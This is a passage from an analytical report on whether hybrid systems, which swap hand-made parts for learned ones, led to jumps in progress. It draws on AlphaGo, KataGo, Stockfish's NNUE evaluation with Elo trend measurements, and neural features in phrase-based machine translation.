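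In a separate experiment on the hand-made planes, the researchers retrained the policy network with only the 12 planes of stones and move history, and its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.7%. Inside AlphaGo's full search, the retrained network won 34% of games against the network with all 48 planes, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. Putting back the eight planes for liberties raised its win rate to 40% and cut the deficit to about 70 points.

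Someone trying to remove the human knowledge from AlphaGo in 2015 could therefore have dropped most of its input planes with only a modest loss in performance, at least in the policy network. Dropping the rollouts would have hurt performance far more.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, kept this design but used larger networks. DeepMind also trained its value network on games that AlphaGo itself had played and repeated the process several times.

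AlphaGo Zero went much further in removing hand-made parts in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program learns from no human games and does no rollouts. Its input has 17 planes. Eight show its own stones in the current and seven previous positions, eight show the opponent's, and one gives the colour to move. A single network both rates moves and estimates who will win.

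The program gets its training targets from its own search. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 30%, but after 1,600 simulations the search has spent 30% of its visits on A and 60% on B. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training shifts the network's probabilities towards those shares, and the next search starts from better ratings. When the game ends, training also shifts the network's estimates towards the actual result. In symbols, training reduces

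(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result and v the network's estimate of it, π the shares of visits and p the network's probabilities. The last term discourages large weights θ in the network.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained for three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and then beat it 100 games to none in a match. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee. It learned to read ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

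Some knowledge of Go remained in AlphaGo Zero. The researchers gave the program the rules and a way to score finished games, matched the network's shape to the board, and used the equivalence of rotated and mirrored positions. They also let an automatic procedure tune the search settings. AlphaGo Zero is close to a fully learned player by this report's definition, but people wrote the tree search around the network.

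To test the value of human games, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate people. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better within 24 hours of training. The set of human games was fixed, while self-play could keep producing new ones as long as the computers ran, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number.

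In another experiment, the researchers trained four networks of different designs on the same 2 million games of self-play and put each one into AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain layers with *residual* ones, in which each block adds its input to its output, added over 600 Elo points. Using one network to predict both moves and results, instead of two separate networks, added about another 600. The residual networks were also more than three times as deep as the plain ones, so some of the first gain may have come from the extra depth.

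Together, these two changes added roughly 1,200 points, while the final AlphaGo Zero stood 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. The two figures come from different experiments and may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that better general-purpose network design could account for much of the gain that one might otherwise credit to discarding human knowledge. The residual design came from image recognition, and a hybrid could have used it too.

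The second change is also relevant to the worry that replacing parts one at a time may never deliver the advantage of training them together. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute the benefit of the combined network partly to speed, but mostly to the two tasks forcing it to develop one representation that served both. Improving either of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks could not have produced this shared representation.

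### Why the match with AlphaGo Master is not a clean test

DeepMind did build such a hybrid, AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online by 60 games to none in January 2017. It used AlphaGo Zero's search, type of network and method of learning from self-play. According to the Methods section of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, it also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and rollouts, and started training from human games.

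A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 363 points, similar to the 327-point lead in the wider tournament.

| | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Input | AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features | Stones, recent positions, colour to move |
| Rollouts | Yes | No |
| Start of training | Human games | Random play |
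| Network | Same type, size not given | 40 residual blocks |
| Length of training | Not given | 40 days |
| Hardware in the match | 4 chips | 4 chips |

At least three things changed at once, and possibly five, because the paper doesn't give Master's network size or training time. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero also had retuned search settings and a table for recognising positions it had already reached by another order of moves. The description of Master mentions neither. AlphaGo Zero also considers moves that fill its own eyes (the protected empty points that keep a group alive), which all earlier programs had ruled out.

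The rollouts may have held AlphaGo back by adding noise to network evaluations that were already good, or training on human games may have left habits that self-play never quite removed. The hand-made parts may also have been harmless, and AlphaGo Zero may have pulled ahead because it trained for longer. A clean test would add the features, the rollouts and the human games to AlphaGo Zero one at a time, with everything else fixed, but Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report no such test.

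The match does show that a program could do without all three and still be the strongest in the world, even though removing the rollouts alone had lowered AlphaGo's rating by more than 700 points in 2015. This fits Sutton's view that built-in knowledge stops being useful in the long run. But the match can't show whether removing that knowledge also helped, as he predicts.

### KataGo puts some of the knowledge back

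AlphaGo Zero's method needed a great deal of computing. DeepMind's main Go run with AlphaZero, a version of the method that also played chess and shogi, used the equivalent of about 41 years of processing on a single Google chip. Facebook's reproduction, ELF OpenGo, used the equivalent of about 74 years on a single graphics processor (GPU). *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that surpassed ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of what ELF OpenGo had used.

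KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but David Wu put some hand-made features back. Its input includes groups with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again. He also added Go-specific training targets, so the network has to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, as well as who wins. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the ownership of each point gives a hint of where the mistake was, which the result alone does not.

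Wu trained each version for about two days with a different technique left out, and compared the versions after the same amount of self-play computing. The last column shows the estimated extra time each version needs to reach a given strength.

| Removed | Elo | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | 1.00× |
| Go-specific inputs and end-of-game rules | 1,168 | 1.55× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65× |
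| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60× |
| Varying the length of the search | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration and clean-up of its results | 1,276 | 1.25× |

(These ratings are on a different scale from DeepMind's, so only the differences are comparable, and only roughly.)

Removing the Go-specific inputs led to a loss of 161 points, not far from the 115 that AlphaGo lost without its hand-made planes. The test also removed two small rules that shorten the end of the game, so the inputs alone may account for a little less than 161 points. If the price of computing halves every two years, a 1.55-fold saving in computing is equivalent to about fifteen months of falling prices.

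The two Go-specific rows together save a factor of 1.55 × 1.65, or about 2.6, while the four general techniques save about 3.6. Sutton's lesson holds in one respect, since the general improvements did more. But hand-made knowledge was still well worth using for a developer with fewer than thirty GPUs, two years after AlphaGo Zero had shown that it was dispensable. The shift to general methods in Go was almost complete when this developer, working with a smaller budget, partly reversed it.

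The ablations don't show whether the hand-made inputs raise the strength KataGo can eventually reach or only help it get there sooner. Wu's short runs had reached about professional strength, and he expected several of the general techniques to become more valuable with longer training. The inputs might become less valuable, as the network learns to read liberties and ladders for itself. KataGo's code and the trained networks and data from its main run are public, so another group could repeat the test with a much longer run.

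### How far ahead of the trend

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the size of the jump in Go during their discussion of takeoff. Christiano first measured it in stones, the unit used for handicaps in Go. He said that programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that by DeepMind's figures AlphaGo and then AlphaGo Zero had moved seven to ten stones ahead of this trend. He attributed about three of those stones to greater computing power, leaving about six years of progress, which he thought was probably still a little too high.

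Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a unit for measuring strength at Go. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and whether stones compress the differences between professionals. More broadly, he worried that people can usually find a measure that makes events look predictable in hindsight.

DeepMind's handicap games partly support his suspicion. Four handicap stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 Elo points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458, so a stone has no fixed value in Elo. Christiano replied that by "stone" he had meant a fixed Elo difference, using DeepMind's conversion of 230 points to one amateur rank. His reply answers the complaint about handicaps, but not the one about choosing measures in hindsight.

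He then redid the sum in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. The jump is therefore

(3,200 − 5 × 200) / 200 = 11 years

Christiano subtracted at least two years for the better hardware that AlphaGo Zero used during games. He also adjusted for self-play, because ratings based on games between related programs exaggerate the differences at the top. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues agree that their ratings would be unrealistically high if they weren't anchored to results against human players. Christiano first said seven to nine years, then gave about ten as his best guess. Measuring in Elo instead of stones had roughly doubled his estimate, moving it toward Yudkowsky's view.

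His starting point may be too early, which would make the jump larger. In DeepMind's tournament, the gap between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone was 3,256 points, which matches his figure, but that was the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If the trend starts there, we subtract only two years of ordinary progress, which leaves a jump of just over 14 years before any allowance for hardware or self-play. The estimate also depends heavily on the figure of 200 points a year, which Christiano described as rough.

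The total hides several steps, and DeepMind's ratings make it possible to separate them.

| Program | Elo | Gain | Years at 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 version | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

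Most of AlphaGo's gain in playing strength came while it was still a hybrid. The first three programs, which used hand-made features, rollouts and human games, account for 90% of the gain. DeepMind removed these parts in the last step, which accounts for the other 10%, and some of that may be due to longer training. If self-play inflates the later ratings, the last step's true contribution is even smaller.

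No single step amounted to ten years of progress, but the steps came so close together that the field made roughly sixteen years of progress in about two, which few people would call gradual. The hybrid stage did divide the change into steps, but each was large because DeepMind's researchers kept finding learned components that were far better than what they replaced.

Hardware explains part of the first step. The AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. With 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, its rating was 2,890. With 2 GPUs it was 2,738, but with one it fell to 2,181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone, or a little over a year of progress. The learned parts needed enough computing power before most of their advantage appeared.

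Combining a network with a search wasn't enough either. Tian and Zhu's hybrid also combined them at about the same time and reached 5 dan, but Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on the same server without deep networks. AlphaGo also had a value network and, according to Christiano, far more engineering effort than anyone had previously put into Go. He isn't surprised by a large jump in a field where so few people had been trying. If DeepMind had stayed out, the first hybrids in Go would have been roughly level with the best older programs, as they were in speech recognition.

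## Stockfish's neural evaluation, measured in matches

In chess, the general method came before the hybrid. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by self-play as AlphaGo Zero had, beat Stockfish in 2017, when Stockfish was still entirely hand-designed. Stockfish's developers kept their hand-written evaluation for almost three more years. They then replaced it with a small neural network but kept their own search, and Stockfish went on to dominate computer chess.

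Volunteers write Stockfish and test their changes on a shared system called Fishtest, which plays thousands of games between the current version and the proposed one. This lets them measure the effect of swapping one component to within about two Elo points.

### The hand-written evaluation and the search around it

The evaluation function in Stockfish 11 and earlier added up terms for chess concepts, such as the position and activity of the pieces and attacks on the king, and adjusted for the phase of the game. In an invented example, an advanced pawn might earn a bonus of 20 hundredths of a pawn in the middlegame and 100 in the endgame, so it would earn 60 halfway between the two. Experts chose the concepts and used Fishtest to help tune the numbers.

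Writing such terms is difficult because strong players can't always explain their judgements. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder. After Shredder made a bad move, Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with the move so he could fix the program. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that."

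The search uses *alpha-beta pruning*. Suppose the program has calculated that move B guarantees it a score of at least 0. It then examines move A and finds a reply that leads to −5. It can drop A without checking other replies, because the opponent would choose that reply or one even worse for the program. Pruning never changes the result of the search. *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) explains that pruning lets a program search twice as deep with the same amount of computing if it examines the best moves first.

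Other shortcuts are riskier. A program can search unpromising-looking moves less deeply, and return to them only if the shallow search finds something good. It can also check what would happen if it skipped its turn, and stop searching a position if it would still be doing so well that the opponent would avoid that position. At the end of each line, it keeps following captures until none are left, because counting the pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading.

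This design needs a very fast evaluation. The last version with only the hand-written evaluation searched 2.3 million positions a second on one desktop processor, according to *Useful data*, a page on Stockfish's wiki. A network as large as AlphaZero's would have been far too slow.

### AlphaZero and Leela

*truth from zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

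Critics objected to the conditions of the match. DeepMind gave both programs exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for hard ones. Critics also complained that Stockfish had too little memory for its table of positions, and that DeepMind had used Stockfish 8, which was then a year old. In December 2018, DeepMind published a longer match in *Science*, with three hours for each side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a lead of only 52 Elo points.

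The difference in hardware was another problem, and the longer match didn't solve it. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips, and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. Maharaj, Polson and Turk note in *Chess AI* (2021) that each kind of program runs badly on the other's hardware, so testers can only make the hardware roughly equivalent.

Stockfish was gaining about 50 points a year at the time, so AlphaZero's 100-point lead over a year-old version put it about a year ahead of the trend. Its 52-point lead would have put it roughly on the trend. In Go, DeepMind's programs had moved ahead by more than ten years of progress. Their lead was probably smaller in chess mainly because their opponents there had a good hand-written evaluation function, which Go programmers hadn't been able to write.

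DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero, so volunteers built a reproduction called Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. It won a season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a contest between chess programs. Stockfish took the title back in October 2019, still using its hand-written evaluation. In January 2020, the Stockfish team announced that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That gain came from hundreds of small improvements made by hand and was larger than AlphaZero's lead in either match, although the two figures were measured against different opponents and AlphaZero never played the new version.

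Leela's network rates each move and directs the search towards the promising ones, while Stockfish examines far more positions with less guidance. Maharaj and his co-authors compared Leela with Stockfish 14, which already had a neural evaluation, on Plaskett's puzzle, an ending that had baffled several grandmasters in 1987. Stockfish found the winning first move in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela hadn't found it after 60 million positions, partly because its network had given the move a probability of only 7.4%. When the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million. One puzzle is little evidence of overall strength, but these results show why it was attractive to combine a better evaluation with Stockfish's broad search.

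### How the network works

Yu Nasu introduced this combination in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. He called his design an *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE (the initials are in reverse order). The design relies on a search visiting long series of positions, each differing from the previous one by only one move.

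Each input is a yes-or-no fact about one king and one other piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and there is a white knight on f3". The king can stand on 64 squares, the other piece can stand on 64 squares, and there are 10 kinds of other piece (five for each colour). That makes

64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960

inputs for White's king and the same number for Black's. (*Stockfish NNUE*, a page of the Chess Programming Wiki, counts 41,024, because the code still had 64 inputs that only made sense in shogi.)

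At most 30 of the 40,960 inputs can be true at once, because there are never more than 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input has 256 learned weights. For each side, the program adds up the weights of the true inputs, which gives 256 sums. With 30 such pieces on the board, this takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions per side.

The program stores these sums and updates them after each move. When a knight moves from f3 to g5 without capturing, one fact becomes false and another becomes true. The program subtracts the old fact's 256 weights and adds the new fact's 256, which takes 512 operations per side, a fifteenth of the full count. A capture takes 768 because the program also subtracts the captured piece's weights.

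Suppose the first two of White's sums are 40 and −12. The weights for the knight on f3 are 7 and −3, and those for the knight on g5 are 12 and 5. The new sums are

40 − 7 + 12 = 45 and −12 + 3 + 5 = −4

When the white king moves, every fact about it changes, so the program has to recalculate White's sums from scratch. Black's sums describe the pieces in relation to Black's king, so they change only if the move is also a capture or castling.

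The rest of the network is small and takes 17,440 multiplications. The program lists the sums for the side to move, then the opponent's, which makes 512 numbers. It changes any number below 0 to 0 and any above 127 to 127, so the 45 in the example stays the same and the −4 becomes 0. A layer of 32 units combines the 512 numbers, a second layer of 32 units combines the results, and a last unit produces the score.

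All of these calculations use whole numbers. The sums take 16 bits each, and the limit of 127 lets the later layers use 8 bits. Ordinary processors have instructions that work on many small numbers at once, so the network runs quickly without a graphics chip. Sending each position to a graphics chip would take longer than evaluating it on the processor.

In August 2023, Stockfish's developers tested how much the stored sums contribute by making the program recalculate them from scratch each time instead of updating them. Its speed fell by 46%, from about 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million, and it lost 68 Elo points, give or take 9.5.

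### Where the training labels come from

The network is trained on millions of positions, each with a score. In 2020, Stockfish produced these scores by searching each position to a moderate depth with its hand-written evaluation, and the network learned to predict them.

Suppose the hand-written function gives a position +0.5, but a search finds that White will soon lose a pawn and puts the score at −0.5. The network trains on −0.5, so it learns to give such positions a lower score without searching. Using the network at the end of a line therefore gives Stockfish some of the benefit of a deeper search. AlphaGo Zero learned from search too, but the search was its own, whereas Stockfish's network learned from a program full of human knowledge. As in speech recognition, the engineered component produced the labels used to train its replacement.

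Training took few resources by DeepMind's standards. One person or a small group could produce a strong network in a few days, and two volunteers supplied the first networks that Stockfish's developers used.

The source of the labels later changed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the networks for Stockfish 14 (July 2021) trained on billions of positions from the Leela project. By version 18, released in January 2026, the training data had grown to more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For Stockfish 19, released later in 2026, a strong Leela network rescored all the training positions. Stockfish's network now depends for its training on a network from a fully learned player instead of the hand-written evaluation. The Leela network is too slow to use in Stockfish's search but works well for labeling positions.

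### The swap of August 2020

When the Stockfish team added the network to the main program on 6 August 2020, they reported two tests of it against the hand-written evaluation. In the faster test, each side ran on one processor thread and had 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. In the slower test, each side ran on eight threads and had twice as long.

| | Faster test | Slower test |
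|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Won by the network | 24,193 | 12,756 |
| Lost by the network | 8,543 | 2,677 |
| Drawn | 27,264 | 24,567 |
| Elo gain | 92.8 ± 2.1 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

The network achieved this even though it took longer than the old formula to evaluate each position, which cut the search speed by about half. In earlier Stockfish tests, the program gained 218 points, or roughly 73 per doubling, when it had eight times as long as its opponent, which had about a minute per game. If halving the speed lost a similar number of points in 2020, the more accurate evaluations added over 160 points, for a net gain of about 90.

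The neural evaluation made Stockfish stronger immediately, although programmers had spent years tuning the search to the old evaluation. That tuning may have reduced the gain, but the gain was still clear. The staircase model predicts this result when a single component is replaced.

Later in August, the developers gained about 20 more points by bringing the old evaluation back for some positions. The hand-written function was faster, and a rough score is enough when one side is, say, a queen ahead. Stockfish 12, released on 2 September, contained both evaluations. According to the release notes, its jump in strength came from the network and further tuning of the whole program.

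The network also made *tablebases*, another engineered component, less valuable. Tablebases list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces, so chess programs can look up endings in them. With six-piece tablebases, Stockfish 11 gained 15.8 points. Stockfish 12 gained 7.2 and Stockfish 15 only 2.7, each with a margin of error of 1.4. The new evaluation apparently got many endings right that the old one had got wrong without the tables.

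The 2020 gain could have come earlier. In June 2019 Motohiro Isozaki, the author of the shogi program YaneuraOu, predicted that NNUE could make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. Hisayori Noda put it into Stockfish 10 that year to show it could work. Few chess programmers paid attention until May 2020, and the main Stockfish program adopted it three months later.

That delay counts somewhat against Christiano's argument that a crowded field finds easy improvements quickly. Stockfish had many contributors and a testing system that at times played 25,600 games a minute, yet it missed a gain of about 90 points for perhaps a year. The testers were measuring small changes to the existing program, and the idea came from people who worked on another game. But a year is not long, and the early networks of 2019 may have been weaker than those of 2020.

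### Removing the old evaluation and choosing new inputs by hand

By July 2023, Stockfish was using its hand-written evaluation only in nearly decided positions. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three matches of 100,000 games each, in which a version without that evaluation was 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points weaker, with margins of error of about one point. The developers deleted the code anyway, because it made up roughly a quarter of the program and they no longer wanted to maintain it.

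Removing the old evaluation therefore slightly weakened Stockfish. By then the program used it so little that it could hardly have limited the program's strength, which is why removing it did not bring the gain that Sutton's essay might lead one to expect once data was plentiful.

Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without the hand-written evaluation. By then the old formula was used only to score easily decided positions quickly, and a second, smaller network replaced it. People had still decided that the inputs should pair a king with another piece, and they soon chose more inputs, although Lombardo wrote in 2024 that the change had eliminated all human aspects of the evaluation.

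In November 2025, the developers added *threat inputs*. Each one indicates whether a specific piece on one square attacks the square where another specific piece stands, such as a white rook on a1 attacking a black knight on a8. The developers chose to give the network this information, and the network learns in training how much each input matters.

Stockfish's developers probably added them because the network is small. A rook on a1 attacks a8 only if the six squares between them are empty. A large network such as Leela's can work this out from the positions of the pieces, but Stockfish's network has to run millions of times a second, which leaves little computation for it. Ordinary code can find the attacks exactly. AlphaGo's designers gave their network the results of ladders in the same way, and KataGo's developer also put hand-chosen inputs back to save computation.

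The forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025) reproduces the test results. At 10 seconds per game, the new network won only 365 more games than it lost out of 63,424, a gain of 2 points. The gain was nearly 4 points at one minute and 7 in a much longer test. These figures may be a little high, because Fishtest stops such matches as soon as the evidence for a gain is strong enough. On ARM processors, the kind in most phones, the gain was 13.9 points in a separate test of 73,728 games, with a margin of error of 1.9.

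One forum member was surprised that longer games helped, because he expected a better evaluation to matter less as the search got deeper. Another replied that the new inputs slow the program down, so it needs time to make up for the lost speed. More accurate scores may also make the search more efficient.

The Stockfish team added threat inputs in version 18, released in January 2026. In version 19, they removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. They also retired the small second network because the program had played worse in some of the positions that network evaluated. One network now evaluates every position, and it has more hand-chosen inputs than in 2020.

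Stockfish is still a hybrid by the definitions used for speech and Go, because people also wrote and tuned its search for chess. Yet it has stayed ahead of Leela, winning their TCEC finals in seasons 23 to 25 by 58.5–41.5, 58–42 and 52–48, according to *Stockfish (chess)*. A hundred games are too few to measure the lead precisely. But nine years after AlphaZero, the hand-engineered search evidently isn't holding Stockfish back enough for a fully learned player to overtake it.

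### How draws, openings and self-play distort Elo

Draws make a given advantage look smaller. Suppose program A beats program B three times for every loss. If 20 of 100 games are drawn, A wins 60 and loses 20, so it scores 70% and leads by 147 Elo points. If 80 are drawn, A wins 15 and loses 5, so it scores 55% and leads by only 35 points.

In the August 2020 tests, the network won 2.8 games for every loss in the faster test and 4.8 in the slower one, yet its Elo gain was slightly smaller in the slower test because more games were drawn. Applying the Elo formula only to decisive games gives a gain of 181 points in the faster test and 271 in the slower one. A contributor to *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* recommends calculating ratings this way because the gains then don't shrink as games get longer.

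Today's strongest programs nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position. Testers therefore start many games from openings that favour one side, and play each opening twice so that both programs get the better side. This produces more wins, but the Elo difference then depends on the openings. With a minute per game, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo points from unequal openings and by 72 from balanced ones.

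The developers get more consistent results by counting pairs of games instead. A program can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from a pair, and they calculate

100 × log₁₀[(2 × pairs scoring 2 + pairs scoring 1½) / (2 × pairs scoring 0 + pairs scoring ½)]

From balanced openings, Stockfish 17 scored 2 points in 1,196 pairs, 1½ in 12,279 and ½ in 131, and it never scored 0. This gives a fraction of 14,671/131, or 112, and a result of 205. The result from unequal openings is 221, so the figures for the two kinds of opening, which had differed by a factor of more than two, now nearly agree.

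Another way to compare versions is to measure how much extra time the older one needs to play equally well. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 when Stockfish 17 has 10 seconds per game, and about sixteen times as long when Stockfish 17 has a minute.

As in Go, matches between versions of the same program can exaggerate progress, here because the new version may be especially good at exploiting the old one's faults. When Stockfish 12 came out, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and co-author of the rival program Komodo, reported an early lead of 120 points over Stockfish 11. In the thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (daniel71, 2020), he warned that results against unrelated programs might differ.

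*Stockfish 12 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2020) reports ratings of 3,516 for Stockfish 12 and 3,481 for Stockfish 11 on the CCRL list, which rates programs from games against many opponents. The gain was only 35 points, and each rating had a margin of error of about 20 to 25 points, so the true gain could have been close to zero or well over 60. The games were also long, and Stockfish 12 lost only two of about 500, so it had little room to raise its score except by turning draws into wins.

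### Whether the change shows in the chess curve

In his discussion with colleagues, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he expected neural evaluation to show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. Several sets of ratings make it possible to check whether it did.

Stockfish's developers played all the versions from 7 to 15 against each other, with five seconds per game and three different sets of openings. In one set, Stockfish 7 to Stockfish 11 gained 206.5 points in just over four years, or 51 a year. At that pace, the seven and a half months before Stockfish 12 should have brought 32 points. The actual gain was 174, so the jump is

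(174 − 32) / 51 = 2.8 years

The table gives the same calculation for the other openings and for two kinds of independent record. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish releases at three speeds, and its earlier pace covers Stockfish 8 to 11. *ELO progression measured by year*, from rebel13.nl, gives the rating of the best program each year on the CCRL and CEGT lists. For these lists, the earlier pace is the average from 2006 to 2019 on one processor, and the gain is the one in 2020.

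| Record | Earlier pace, points a year | Gain | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish releases, unequal openings | 57 | 174 | 2.4 |
| Stockfish releases, balanced three-move openings | 60 | 217 | 3.0 |
| Stockfish releases, eight-move openings | 51 | 174 | 2.8 |
| Computer Chess Index, 8 seconds per game | 39 | 168 | 3.7 |
| Computer Chess Index, 1 minute | 32 | 105 | 2.6 |
| Computer Chess Index, 2 minutes 24 seconds | 41 | 90 | 1.6 |
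| CEGT, best program | 46 | 125 | 1.7 |
| CCRL, best program | 40 | 38 | 0 |

The jump from Stockfish 11 to 12 includes some ordinary search improvements. The network alone gained 92.8 points in the faster Fishtest match, which equals 1.5 to 1.8 years of progress at the pace of Stockfish's releases.

Neural evaluation therefore produced a noticeable jump in most of these records and no visible jump in one. None of the jumps comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Neural evaluation may not even be the largest step since 2006. Rybka 3, which predates neural evaluation, raised the best CEGT rating by 107 points in 2008, compared with 125 points in 2020. On CCRL, Rybka's gain was 87 points, more than twice the gain in 2020.

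The difference between CCRL and CEGT in 2020 may come partly from their methods. They calculate ratings with different software, and according to rebel13.nl, Kaufman suggested that CCRL's software counts draws twice. Their top programs also differed, with Stockfish 12 first on CEGT and ShashChess first on CCRL.

Measuring jumps in years removes some of the distortion. If self-play doubled every gain, it would double both the earlier pace and the gain of 2020, and the jump would stay the same. The growing number of draws is a more serious problem because it shrinks later gains more than earlier ones, so the true jump may be somewhat larger than the one measured in the long-game records. The size of the jump also depends on the years chosen. If the CEGT trend starts in 2016, the earlier pace is only 31 points a year and the jump is 3.1 years instead of 1.7.

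Other programs also gained from NNUE. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) puts a neural version of Komodo more than 100 points above the best version without a network. On the same list, the hybrid Stockfish 13 had only just overtaken the fully learned Leela, by about five points.

Progress was also faster for a while after the swap. In the developers' five-second games, Stockfish gained 107 to 137 points a year from version 12 to version 15 (April 2022), depending on the openings, more than twice its pace before 2020. Computer Chess Index shows a similar acceleration at its two faster speeds but almost none at the slowest, where Stockfish gained 43 points a year, compared with 41 before.

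The faster pace didn't last on that list, where Stockfish's ratings rose by only 6 to 24 points a year from version 15 to version 18. Draws probably hide some of the later progress, since the gain from version 17 to version 18 was up to 46 points in Stockfish's own tests and between 10 and 31 on Computer Chess Index. Stockfish 19 added up to 44 more in the developers' tests. The network brought a jump equal to a few years' progress at most and about two years of unusually quick improvement, some of it from larger networks and Leela's training data.

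## Public competitions in translation, protein structure and mathematics

In speech and chess, most of the evidence came from developers who tested their own systems. In a recurring competition, an outside body sets new test items each time, and many teams attempt the same ones before a deadline. Teams can't tune their systems to the items in advance, and one table of results may contain an old engineered system, a hybrid and the hybrid's successor. But the items change from round to round, so a higher score may only mean that the organisers picked easier ones.

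### Networks inside phrase-based translation

Before neural networks replaced it, the standard research system for translation was phrase-based. It cut the source sentence into phrases of a few words, looked up possible translations of each in a large table, and searched for the best way to combine them. The probabilities in the table came from counting phrases in texts that people had already translated, so the old system, like the Gaussian mixtures in speech, already took many of its numbers from data.

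The system scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features:

log score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

One feature might be the probability of the phrase pairs, and another the probability that a language model gives to the resulting sentence. Much of the research consisted of inventing more features. Researchers could therefore add a neural network to the system as one more term in the sum.

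Suppose candidate A has a total of −5.0 from the old features and candidate B has −5.2, so A wins. A network is then added with a weight of 0.5, and it gives A a log probability of −1.5 and B −0.9. The totals become −5.75 and −5.65, so B wins. The table, the search and the old features are unchanged.

*Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Devlin, Zbib and colleagues, 2014) describes such a network. It predicts each word of the translation from the three words before it and from eleven words of the source sentence, centred on the word being translated. An older alignment program chooses that central word, so the hybrid depended on the engineered system for this too. At first the network made only 110 predictions a second, which was far too slow for the search. Two shortcuts raised the speed to 1.43 million a second with little loss of accuracy.

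The team added the networks to two versions of their own system, a strong one with many features refined over several years and a simple one with only a few basic features. On the test from a 2012 NIST evaluation, they measured the gain in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation.

| Starting system | Arabic–English | Chinese–English |
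|---|---|---|
| Strong | 49.8 → 52.8 | 33.4 → 34.7 |
| Simple | 43.4 → 49.7 | 30.1 → 32.2 |

In Arabic, the networks improved the simple system as much as all the hand-made refinements together did. The simple system would have come tenth of eleven in the 2012 evaluation without the networks and first with them. The strong system gained half as much. IBM found the same pattern when it added network features at different stages of its speech recipe.

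Devlin and colleagues won the Arabic evaluation in 2012 with a score of 49.5. By 2014, new neural networks had added 3.0 points on the same test, and their other improvements had added 0.3. At the pace of those other improvements, a 3.0-point gain would have taken twenty years, but that pace is calculated from only two results. It is better to compare the gain with the gap between entrants. The 2012 winner led the runner-up by 2.0 points, so the networks added more than the winning margin. In Chinese, they added 1.3 points, which is hardly a break from earlier progress.

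Other hybrids gained less. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a network to score the entries in the phrase table. The network raised an English–French system's score from 33.30 to 33.87, or to 34.64 when combined with a neural language model.

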